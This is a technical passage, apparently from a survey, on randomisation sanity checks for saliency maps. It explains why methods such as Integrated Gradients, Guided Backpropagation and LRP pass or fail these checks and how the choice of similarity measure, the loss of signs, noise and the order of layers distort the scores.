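Whether Integrated Gradients and gradient times input pass the weight randomisation test depends on whether the sign of a score carries meaning. The outline of a bird was still recognisable in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and absolute Spearman correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity all reflected this. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and signed Spearman correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. On that measure the two methods were indistinguishable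 from the plain gradient, which passed.

The other verdicts also involved judgement, because Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical pass mark. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed among the highest, alongside those of the two methods that failed.

A software error also exaggerated part of the result. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the cascade reached the early layers. In their own implementation, the Guided Backpropagation map still stayed the same when the last layer was randomised, so the method still fails the test, but the claim that nothing in the network affects its map does not hold. The bug may also have affected a medical example in the 2018 paper, in which Guided Backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps of an X-ray for a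 network trained to estimate children's bone age and for a copy with entirely random weights.

### Multiplying by the input

The split result for Integrated Gradients is easiest to understand in a linear predictor, *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x*. The gradient is *w*, so random weights turn the gradient map into white noise. Integrated Gradients instead gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\,w_i ,$$

which, with random weights, is a noisy copy of the difference between the input and the baseline. (The 2018 paper prints *w*/2 in place of *w*. That is a slip, because the gradient is the same all along the path and its average is simply *w*. With *w*/2, the scores for the investor's forecast of 115,000 dollars would add up to only 57,500.)

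With a zero baseline, a pixel of brightness 0.9 will usually get a larger absolute score than one of brightness 0.01, whatever the weights, but the random weight determines the sign. The absolute scores therefore still resemble the image while the signed scores look unrelated to it, as Adebayo and colleagues found in Inception v3. They also multiplied images by random vectors, without a network, and found that the structure of the image dominated the product, especially in sparse images such as digits on an empty background.

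In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation by computing Integrated Gradients with and without the factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ). On an Inception network, removing the factor roughly halved the SSIM between original and randomised maps, and the maps looked random from the third stage of the cascade. Spearman correlation was close to zero for both versions from the first stage. In the label test on MNIST, the digit remained visible only with the factor.

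They also tested BERT, a language model they had trained to recognise positive and negative film reviews. Both versions of Integrated Gradients changed as soon as the randomisation began. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and they added up the scores over this list to get one score per word. Positive and negative terms cancel in the sum, so little of the input's own pattern is left. The experiment used few examples, typically one input with ten random draws per layer or an average over ten inputs, but it shows that a result on photographs may not apply to the same method on text.

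### Edges from a random filter

Multiplication by the input cannot explain why plain gradient maps sometimes show outlines too. Adebayo and colleagues derived the reason from their small network with a single 3 × 3 filter, *w*, whose output is

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big).$$

Let *a*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the ReLU at position (*i*, *j*) is active and 0 if it is not. For pixels away from the border of the image, the gradient is

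$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\; w_{km}.$$

The brightness of the image enters this formula only through the zeros and ones in *a*.

A row of eight pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 illustrates this. An arbitrary filter multiplies a pixel's left neighbour by 0.5, the pixel itself by −3 and its right neighbour by 2, and adds the results. The response is 0.5 − 3 + 2 = −0.5 inside the dark stretch, −4.5 at the fifth pixel and −2.5 inside the bright stretch, so the ReLUs at these pixels are inactive. The response is positive only at the fourth pixel, the last dark one, where it is 0.5 − 3 + 10 = 7.5. The gradient is therefore 0.5, −3 and 2 at the third, fourth and fifth pixels, and 0 at all the others inside the row. The map marks the step in brightness although the filter is untrained.

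A different random filter would change the numbers, but the map would still mark the step as long as the step switched a ReLU on or off. In this small network, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all produced maps that looked like the output of an edge detector.

The derivation explains why outlines can survive randomisation, but it does not explain why a method would fail the test outright, as Guided Backpropagation did when its maps stayed nearly constant. The scores 0.5, −3 and 2 are the filter's weights, so they change when the weights change, and the gradient passed the test in the deep Inception network.

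### Guided Backpropagation as image recovery

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) considered a network with one layer of *N* random filters, a ReLU and a random fully connected output layer. They proved that with enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

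The proof follows a single patch of the image, *y*. A filter *w*ᵢ contributes to the map at this patch only if it is active there, meaning that *w*ᵢ · *y* > 0. About half of all random filters satisfy this condition. They point in many directions, but since each of them leans towards *y*, their average points along *y*. Guided Backpropagation also discards every negative signal from above, so it adds these filters up with weights that are never negative. If *V*ᵢ is the weight that connects filter *i* at this patch to the class score, and all random weights have standard deviation *c*, then

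$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_i, 0)\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0] \;\approx\; \frac{N c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

Each patch thus produces a copy of itself, scaled to a standard length, and the overlapping copies form the picture. Because of the scaling, this picture matches the original image only if all patches have about the same overall brightness, which the proof assumes.

In the plain gradient, the weights *V*ᵢ keep their negative values and average to zero, so their contributions cancel and the map is noise. Setting negative signals to zero during the backward pass is therefore the decisive step in Guided Backpropagation, and it also makes the maps look clean.

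The recovery also depends on small filters, because reproducing a small patch takes fewer random vectors than reproducing a whole image. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand random vectors are enough for an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, even though they had shrunk the image for the fully connected network.

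The theorem covers random networks, and Nie and colleagues expect only partial recovery in trained ones. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map, and later convolutional layers remove more patches. They argue that the map still hardly depends on the class because all units in the first fully connected layer of the image classifier VGG-16 send back nearly the same signal. They give little direct evidence for this, since they plotted the incoming weights of only two randomly chosen units.

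The experimental support is better. With trained weights in the convolutional layers of VGG-16 and random weights in the fully connected layers, the Guided Backpropagation map was almost the same as for the fully trained network. Randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the map. The method's maps therefore depend on learned weights, but mostly on those that determine which parts of the image pass through the early layers.

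### How backpropagation rules lose the last layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in a wider family of methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and its relatives, which use modified backpropagation rules instead of the gradient. Of the modified rules they tested, only DeepLIFT gave maps that depended on the later layers. They excluded the most common version of LRP from this group because it is equivalent to gradient times input.

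Their proof concerns the *z*⁺ rule, which several of these methods use. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from the units below. The rule ignores the negative contribution and passes ¾ of the unit's relevance to the first unit and ¼ to the second. If a matrix *Z*ₗ⁺ collects all these shares for layer *l*, the map is

$$r_0 = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, r_n ,$$

where *r*ₙ holds the score of the chosen class. None of the matrices has a negative entry, and a long product of such matrices tends to lose almost all information about the vector on its right.

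In a network with two units per layer, where every matrix has the columns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), relevance that starts entirely on the first output unit becomes (0.6, 0.4) one layer down, and relevance that starts on the second becomes (0.4, 0.6). After three layers the results are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), so the two classes have almost the same map. The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone, and each further multiplication gives vectors inside that cone. The cone narrows with every layer towards a single direction.

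In the limit, the product is a matrix of rank 1, which one can write as *c*γᵀ for two vectors *c* and γ. Applied to any vector *v*, it gives

$$(c\,\gamma^{\mathsf T})\,v = (\gamma\cdot v)\,c .$$

The layers near the input determine the direction *c*, and therefore the pattern of the map. The later layers affect only the factor γ · *v*. The software removes the size of this factor when it rescales the map for display, so the later layers can at most flip the map's sign.

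The theorem concerns an infinite product of matrices, and it requires that the sequence of matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. A real network has finitely many layers, so the narrowing may be incomplete when the signal reaches the input. It is quick in fully connected layers and slower in convolutional ones, whose units take input from only part of the image.

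To measure it, Sixt and colleagues started from two random relevance vectors at a late layer and sent both back through the network. They then computed the cosine of the angle between the results, where 1 means the same direction. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another image classifier, nearly all the modified rules reached a cosine of at least 0.99. DeepLIFT did not converge. In a network of only six layers, the *z*⁺ rule's median cosine exceeded 0.999999.

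The weight-randomisation test on 200 ImageNet photographs divided the methods in the same way. For the converging rules, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after some convolutional layers were randomised. Because randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a map, Sixt and colleagues also compared the inverted map and kept the higher score. A sign flip therefore counted as no change, although it would have counted as a complete reversal under signed Spearman correlation.

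DeepLIFT is a good test of this explanation. It keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets each influence the other as they pass backward through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. However, negative values do not always prevent convergence. A version of LRP that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1 still converged, and versions with much larger weights produced noisy maps.

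A popular compromise applies the gradient-like LRP rule to the fully connected layers and a converging rule to the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the resulting maps change when the weights are randomised. But the later layers only make whole regions stronger or weaker and don't affect the fine detail, which is the reason for preferring these maps to the coarse ones of Grad-CAM. A similarity score could still count this change as a pass.

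The matrix argument does not cover Guided Backpropagation, because applying a ReLU to the backward signal makes the computation nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues for that case. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a single theory that does not require non-negative matrices. It applies to LRP, Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad, a related method that discards all but the largest backward signals.

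Sixt and colleagues concede that the defect may do little harm in some tasks, such as diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where local, low-level features predict the disease and the image contains no competing object. But the user must then know beforehand that low-level features are the ones that matter, which is often what they want to learn from the map.

### What the tests cost

Randomising weights requires no training. For a network with 17 blocks, a full cascade requires 17 additional maps per image for each random draw. Sixt and colleagues ran all their experiments, covering three networks and more than a dozen methods and variants, in about a day on one machine with two graphics cards. The test takes longer for methods that evaluate the network many times per map, such as Integrated Gradients or SHAP. It also requires access to the weights, so researchers can't run it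 on a model that is available only through an online service.

The label test requires a second complete training run, the original training data and a predictor large enough to memorise arbitrary labels. On MNIST, the extra run takes little compute. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) trained their ImageNet classifiers for 600 passes through the data, and a label test would have required another 600 to produce a network with no practical use. Many researchers also download trained networks instead of training their own.

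This extra training is probably the main reason researchers run the label test less often. Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied it only to MNIST and their text classifier, and reported the results in appendices. With a pretrained model such as BERT, researchers can shorten the second training run by shuffling only the labels for the final training stage. But the network then keeps what it learned in pretraining, so the test covers only what the final stage added.

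### How researchers use the tests now

The weight test has become routine. Dembinsky and colleagues list it among the standard metrics for fidelity, and papers from 2025 and 2026 often include it in an appendix as a brief check on a new method. These checks differ in what they randomise, which affects what a method must do to pass.

Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, attribute predictions to wavelet coefficients, which describe an image at several scales, instead of to pixels. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the rank correlation with the original maps fell significantly as the randomisation progressed. They describe randomising the network from the first layer up, an order that Adebayo and colleagues used only to supplement the usual cascade. This order is a much weaker test of the defect that Sixt and colleagues found, because a method whose maps depend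 only on the early layers will react at the first step. Guided Backpropagation would probably do so too, because its maps blur when the first layer is random.

Randomising the whole network at once has the same limitation. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method whose maps look rather like the output of an edge detector, and uses full randomisation on 100 photographs to rule out the possibility that the method only detects edges. The Pearson correlation between original and randomised maps was 0.278, and the regions marked in the two maps overlapped by only 4% of their combined area. This is good evidence that the method does more than detect edges, but it does not show that the maps depend on the layers that decide between classes.

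The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result of the test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests the built-in maps of a classifier for medical images. Their cosine similarity before and after full randomisation was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the rank correlation between image patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth maps with no negative scores have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks are. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses absolute Spearman correlation and HOG similarity, and deliberately leaves out SSIM because later work found that such scores can stay misleadingly high.

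*LAYER* (2025), a medical-imaging study of low back pain, reports that the average size of the scores for different tissue layers dropped significantly when the network's weights were random. This is weak evidence, because a random network may have smaller gradients, which would shrink all scores without changing their ranking.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) used a more careful design on a weather-forecasting network. It randomised the weights with five different seeds and compared the maps of the trained and random networks with each other and with the input, which helps to show whether a map merely copies the input. It used 50 randomly chosen forecast targets and 50 with especially large errors, and tested the differences for statistical significance. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both did well, unlike in the 2018 tests on photographs.

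The label test is less common in this recent work, and some researchers replace it with a test that takes less compute. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), the first check randomises ten randomly chosen layers, and the second shuffles the pixels of the test images and measures how much the maps change. Shuffling pixels needs no retraining, but an edge detector would pass easily because its output changes completely when the image does. The check therefore cannot show whether a map depends on what the predictor learned from the labels.

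Researchers also draw different conclusions from the results. Jeanneret and colleagues built a classifier that generates its own maps, and found correlations below 0.5 after the cascade began. They concluded that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees", which is more than the test can support. Sarpong and Commey are as cautious as Nauta and colleagues about interpreting a pass, although in their reporting checklist they ask only that the map "change substantially" and give no number.

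Failing the test does not always lead to a method's rejection either. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that the maps of SplitLRP, one of the methods under study, barely changed (HOG similarity of about 0.99, Spearman correlation of about 1.00). The paper cites published criticism of the cascading test and treats the test only as a complementary diagnostic. However, one would also expect this result if SplitLRP's backward rule converged like the ones Sixt and colleagues analysed, and the fault would then lie with the method rather than the test.

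## What distorts the weight-randomisation score, and the proposed repairs

A high similarity score in the weight-randomisation test can mean that an attribution method does not depend on the predictor's weights. It can also arise because the researcher dropped the signs of the attributions, because the randomised network still does part of what the trained one did, or because the images contain only one object to highlight. Noise can cause a low score. Critics of the test have documented these effects since 2018, and some have proposed new versions of it.

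### Missing signs and shared zeros

The first criticism predates *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In a short workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights produced maps much like those of trained networks. They had taken the absolute value of every score before comparing the maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that this step explained much of the similarity for Integrated Gradients, a method they had helped to develop.

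An image of three pixels, *x* = (10, 1, 0), illustrates the problem. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's brightness by an average gradient. Suppose two networks have the average gradients (0.5, −0.8, 0.3) and (−0.6, 0.7, −0.2). The maps are then (5, −0.8, 0) and (−6, 0.7, 0). Their absolute values, (5, 0.8, 0) and (6, 0.7, 0), put the pixels in the same order, so Spearman's ρ is 1. With the signs kept, the first map ranks the pixels 1, 3, 2 and the second ranks them 3, 1, 2, which gives

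$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(2^2 + 2^2 + 0^2)}{3\,(3^2-1)} = -1 .$$

The brightest pixel gets the largest absolute score from both gradients, and only its sign depends on the weights. Over a whole image, random signs bring the correlation to about 0 instead of −1. Sundararajan and Taly found this on 50 MNIST images, where the signed correlation dropped to zero as they randomised a small convolutional network.

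Black pixels, which always score exactly 0, inflate the absolute correlation further, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. If two large maps share a fraction *p* of zeros and their other scores are positive and unrelated, the expected correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2},$$

which is 0.86 when half of the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are. With signed scores the zeros fall in the middle of the ranking instead of at the bottom, and on average they add nothing.

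Sundararajan and Taly therefore repeated the absolute comparison on the non-black pixels alone. The correlation fell sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer, but levelled off at about 0.4. They then multiplied digit images by pairs of unrelated random vectors, with no network involved, and got an average correlation of 0.424. So for this method and these images, two maps with unrelated gradients score about 0.4, and a researcher who expected 0 would wrongly conclude that some of the original gradients had survived.

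Sundararajan and Taly also redrew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate colours. Parts of a handwritten 8 then visibly switched from evidence for the class to evidence against it, a change the absolute-value maps had hidden. They claimed only that the workshop paper had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy, not that the method is trustworthy. They examined one method on one data set, and left open how viewers would interpret the redrawn maps. In the longer paper that followed, Adebayo and colleagues reported the signed and absolute correlations side by side.

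### Noise earns a good score

Dropped signs make a method look worse than it is, while noise makes it look better. In 2023, Binder, Weber and colleagues, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved this for SSIM. Their theorem treats the two maps as random variables. It holds the average score in each window fixed and assumes that the expected covariance σ<sub>AB</sub> of the two maps is not negative. The expected absolute SSIM is then lowest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

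$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}.$$

Suppose the means are equal, so the first fraction in the SSIM formula is 1, both variances are 0.04, and *C*₂ = 0.0009. Two uncorrelated maps then score 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. Two maps with a covariance of 0.03 score (0.06 + 0.0009)/0.0809, or about 0.75. The lower score counts as the better result, although two images of pure noise would achieve it.

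Partial noise also improves a method's score without making the method more sensitive to the weights. If both maps of the second pair contain independent noise with a variance of 0.04, the covariance stays at 0.03 while the variances double, and SSIM falls from 0.75 to 0.38. Rescaling the maps afterwards doesn't undo the effect, because it changes the variances and the covariance together.

The gradients of deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, changing abruptly between neighbouring inputs, which is known as gradient shattering. Running the method twice on the same input does not reveal this, because the gradient is the same each time. Binder and colleagues write that gradient times input inherits the noise, and that Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad inherit less of it because they average over many gradients. They conclude that the test cannot separate the effect of randomisation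 from the amount of noise in a method's maps, so it is a poor basis for ranking methods.

### What a faithful map should keep

Binder and colleagues also question the assumption that an ideal map changes completely. They write the network as

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R),$$

where φ stands for the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and *g* for the upper layers, whose weights θ<sub>R</sub> are random. If φ does not respond to a feature, neither does *f*, whatever *g* computes. A faithful map must give that feature a score near zero both before and after randomisation.

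For example, suppose the lower layers compute only ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and discard *x*₃. Where the ReLU is active, the gradient map has the form (*c*, *c*, 0) for every *g*, so randomising *g* changes only *c*. Unless *c* is zero, the absolute Spearman correlation between the original and the randomised map is 1, the worst possible result, even though both maps are exactly right.

To see this in a real network, Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12, randomised the layers above it with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps for three photographs. The outline of a fish, the fingers holding it and the flagstick on a golf course still stood out, while the lake, the skin and the grass remained unimportant. Maps of the activity at layer 12 showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the lower layers determined much of it.

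Large activations tend to persist as well. Suppose a randomised unit receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as every activation in the other. With weights drawn from a normal distribution around zero, the strong group's total contribution is positive half of the time. A second theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that, in those cases, the weak group matches or exceeds it with a probability of at most

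$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan(10) \approx 0.03 .$$

Regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore usually keep large scores. The theorem covers only a single unit. Random weights can still reverse the sign of a contribution, so the effect mainly applies to absolute scores.

Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, preserve still more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. They used LRP to split the map into the part that ran through the randomised weights, which changed a great deal, and the part that ran through the skip connection, which barely changed and dominated the total. A method that produced a completely different map would have misrepresented the network, which still behaved much as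 before.

The skip-connection argument is strongest when researchers randomise one layer at a time. The usual cascade starts with the output layer, which immediately destroys the link between features and classes. A faithful map may then keep its blank and strongly active regions, but there is little reason for it to keep the evidence for a particular class. Binder and colleagues also don't say how similar a faithful map should remain, so their argument cannot show that any specific method is faithful. Nor does it apply to Nie and colleagues' proof that Guided Backpropagation approximately copies the image even in a network with no trained layers.

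Binder and colleagues were motivated by a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and LRP do badly under weight randomisation but well in occlusion tests, which blur image patches in order of their scores and measure how quickly the predictor loses confidence. In occlusion tests on ResNet-50 and two other image classifiers, both methods clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Binder and four of the co-authors had helped to invent LRP. This does not affect the proofs, but it is a reason to look for the same conflict in other groups' results. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect test, since it creates unnatural images and the result depends on how the patches are hidden.

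### When a random network highlights the right object

The test images can also make the maps for trained and randomised networks similar. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained classifier highlights the digit, and a random network may respond to it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps are then no evidence against the attribution method. They suspect the same problem with ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object.

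In their terms, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses for the comparison. They propose to average the difference between the maps over several tasks,

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; f_t) - S(x; f')\big]\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where *S*(*x*; *f*) is the map for image *x*, *f*<sub>t</sub> is a network trained on task *t*, and *f*′ is a random network. The original test is the special case in which *t* is the standard task for those images. Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to stop there, and designed tasks for which the correct map should look different from a random network's:

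- **Half digits:** They deleted the lower half of every second MNIST digit, on average, and trained a network to tell intact digits from cut ones.
- **Digits and shapes:** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy.
- **Paired photographs:** They placed two small photographs in one image, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the object from the first of two groups of classes determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

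Guided Backpropagation passed on all three tasks. The plain gradient also passed on the tasks where Yona and Greenfeld compared the two methods. In the paired photographs, the trained network's map marked the espresso, while the maps of a random network and of a network without the additional training marked both objects. Since both methods pass, Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to choose between them.

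The experiments relied on judging example maps by eye and gave no similarity scores. They also replaced the whole network, whereas the main complaint about Guided Backpropagation is that it ignores the last layers. A network trained to find espressos among baboons probably learns different early and middle layers, so a method that depends only on those layers would pass. The experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never reflects what a network has learned, but they don't refute the narrower complaint about the last layers.

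### Other data and other networks

The random network can lower the score if it causes numerical errors in the map computed after randomisation, because that map will then differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the method's sensitivity. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, which is the error in using a map to predict how the output changes when the input does. For Integrated Gradients on their Inception network, infidelity rose from 2.8 to 12.7 million by the third stage of the cascade. They suggest that random weights made the network's output less smooth, so the gradients became noisier and the numerical average behind Integrated Gradients less accurate. Larger outputs would also increase infidelity.

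Replacing the ReLUs with a smoother function reduced the error considerably. The effect also depends on how one draws the random weights, which many papers mention only briefly. In BERT, infidelity stayed low throughout, and the typical cosine similarity between original and randomised maps was close to zero.

Some of the familiar results reverse when the data are brain scans. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, trained small three-dimensional convolutional networks to recognise what people were doing or feeling from functional magnetic resonance imaging. The three data sets covered pain and social rejection, body movements, and pictures held in memory, with 44 to 58 people in each. They ran both randomisation tests on nine attribution methods and measured the similarity of maps by mutual information, which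 is how much can be learned about one map's scores from the other's. Guided Backpropagation was among the best methods in both tests but among the less faithful in their occlusion test.

The table below compares their results with those of Binder and colleagues. "Better" and "worse" are relative to the other methods in the same study.

| Method | Photographs, randomisation | Photographs, occlusion | Brain scans, randomisation | Brain scans, occlusion |
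|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Better | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Gradient times input | Better | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Integrated Gradients | Better | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Guided Backpropagation | Worse | Better | Better | Worse |
| LRP | Worse | Better | Worse | Better |

Three of the five methods have opposite results in the two studies, but in both studies, every method in the table that does well under randomisation does badly under occlusion, and vice versa. Two other methods in the brain study don't fit this pattern. DeepLift SHAP, which averages DeepLift maps over many reference inputs, did well on both tests, and SmoothGrad did badly on both.

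The size of the networks may explain the change for Guided Backpropagation. Its tendency to copy the input requires many filters per layer, and Thomas and colleagues used only four or eight. The similarity measure may have hurt the results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Mutual information, like a correlation of absolute values, treats a map and its sign-reversed copy as a perfect match. No experiment directly supports either explanation, but both are reasons not to assume that a verdict reached on photographs holds in another field.

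### Changing the order of the layers

Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test. They recommend using the score only to decide whether randomisation changes a map at all, not to compare methods. They also suggest measuring the change only in features the lower layers respond to, and removing whatever passes through skip connections before comparing. Both corrections depend on the architecture, so the test would no longer be the same for every network.

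A simpler suggestion is to randomise the lower layers first, working up from the input. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried both orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The classifiers' accuracy fell to chance after the first randomised layer in either order, but SSIM fell faster when randomisation began at the input. The methods' scores also moved closer together, and Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the *z*⁺ rule, which had seemed almost unaffected by the weights, responded clearly. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

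Hedström and colleagues regard this as a fairer test because it disrupts the network more thoroughly. But the new order also hides the defect that Sixt and colleagues found in the *z*⁺ rule, whose maps depend mainly on the early layers. A study can avoid choosing by running both orders, as *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) does for a method that explains the representations inside a network. It also adds a third run that randomises each layer separately. In both orders, the maps lost their structure after the first layer was randomised.

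### Averaging out the noise

Hedström and colleagues also redesigned the score. Their smooth version takes *N* noisy copies of the input, averages the maps of the trained network over these copies, does the same for the randomised network, and only then compares:

$$\hat q = \rho\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e_i,\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \hat e_{l,i}\right).$$

Here *e*ᵢ is the trained network's map for the *i*-th noisy copy, *ê*<sub>l,i</sub> is the map after randomisation up to layer *l*, and ρ is any similarity measure; they use SSIM. A low value is still better. They recommend *N* = 50 because the scores changed little beyond that.

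Hedström and colleagues also changed how the maps are brought to a common scale. The original test used each map's smallest and largest scores, so one extreme pixel could determine the scale. If a single pixel scores 20 and all others lie between 0 and 1, the others end up in the lowest twentieth of the range. Hedström and colleagues follow Binder and colleagues in dividing by the square root of the average squared score, which is less sensitive to single pixels.

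As the noise theorem predicts, smoothing greatly raised the similarity scores of the gradient and SmoothGrad but hardly changed those of Guided Backpropagation or the *z*⁺ rule. The largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. These results support the theory, as Hedström and colleagues say, but they also show that this noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap, unless smoothing with 50 copies leaves much of the noise in place.

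The smooth version needs 50 times as many maps. It is also hard to interpret for SmoothGrad, which already averages over noisy copies. A developer who uses raw gradient maps will see the noise in them, so a score for the smoothed maps measures a method the developer isn't using.

### Comparing entropy instead of similarity

The second redesign drops the comparison of pixels. It sorts the scores of a map into *B* bins, here 100, and calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram,

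$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i ,$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of scores in bin *i*. Entropy is low when most pixels have about the same score and high when the scores spread evenly over the bins. The result of the test is the relative increase after randomising the whole network:

$$\hat q = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)} .$$

Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network has more disordered outputs, so a faithful map should become more complex too. The test result is the relative increase in the map's entropy, and higher is better. If 90% of a map's attribution values fall into one bin and 10% into another, its entropy is 0.325 (with natural logarithms). If randomisation makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.693 and the result is (0.693 − 0.325) / 0.325 = 1.13. The test needs only two maps per image, and layer order no longer matters.

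However, a histogram does not record where the scores are. If randomisation moved all the high scores from the dog to the cat, the entropy would stay the same and the method would get 0, as if nothing had changed. A method could also do well for the wrong reason. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods on this test, possibly because its maps for trained networks leave out areas without edges, while its maps for random networks reproduce more of the picture and so contain a wider range of scores.

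Hedström and colleagues tried ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and data set, and no method was consistently best. Random scores, included as a control, ranked lower on the entropy test than on the original one, which is an improvement. But in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP still ranked below them, though by small margins.

To compare the tests, they measured whether each one gives stable results under minor disturbances of the input or the network and reacts to severe ones. They combined these measurements into a reliability score between 0 and 1. The entropy version scored highest in nine of the 16 combinations of task and attribution methods, and the smooth version in the other seven, with top scores from 0.55 to 0.74. The original test never scored highest, but it beat one of its two replacements in half of the combinations, and many of the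 differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

All ten attribution methods changed at least somewhat under randomisation. The check would therefore have rejected none of them if used as a yes-or-no test, as Binder and colleagues recommend. This supports Yona and Greenfeld's suspicion that the check is too weak. When it is used to rank the methods, the order depends on which version of the check is run.

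Some recent papers add controls instead of a new formula. *GNN-VIEW* compared attributions with the input and found almost no similarity in spatial pattern, which is evidence against the effect that Sundararajan and Taly described. *Playing the network backward* leaves out SSIM on the grounds that structure from the input survives randomisation. This reason applies equally to the absolute Spearman correlation and HOG similarity it keeps, because a blank region that stays blank raises those scores too.

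### When the similarity measure decides

A method's ranking can depend heavily on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* reports a test of six methods on 28 medical images with full randomisation. By cosine similarity, Integrated Gradients was the most sensitive, at 0.628, while RISE, which scores pixels by hiding random parts of the image, seemed almost completely insensitive, at 0.999. By the overlap of the top tenth of image patches, RISE was the most sensitive, at 0.096, about what chance would give, and Integrated Gradients was second to last, at 0.225.

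SplitLRP, the method from January 2026 whose maps barely reacted to randomisation of the last three layers of VGG-16, is a harder case. The HOG and Spearman results suggest a clear failure, but *Hidden Monotonicity* also reports SSIM:

| Method | HOG similarity | Signed Spearman correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, four configurations | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45–0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
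| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.62 |

SplitLRP is almost completely insensitive to weight randomisation when similarity is measured by Spearman correlation, while the other two methods pass easily. It is the most sensitive of the three when similarity is measured by SSIM.

The two measures can diverge this far because Spearman correlation considers only the order of the scores, while SSIM also responds to their size. If one map is simply 2.6 times the other, ρ is exactly 1. Ignoring the small constants, SSIM is

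$$\left(\frac{2\times 2.6}{1+2.6^2}\right)^2 \approx 0.45 .$$

A change of scale or contrast could thus produce SplitLRP's SSIM scores without any change in which pixels matter most.

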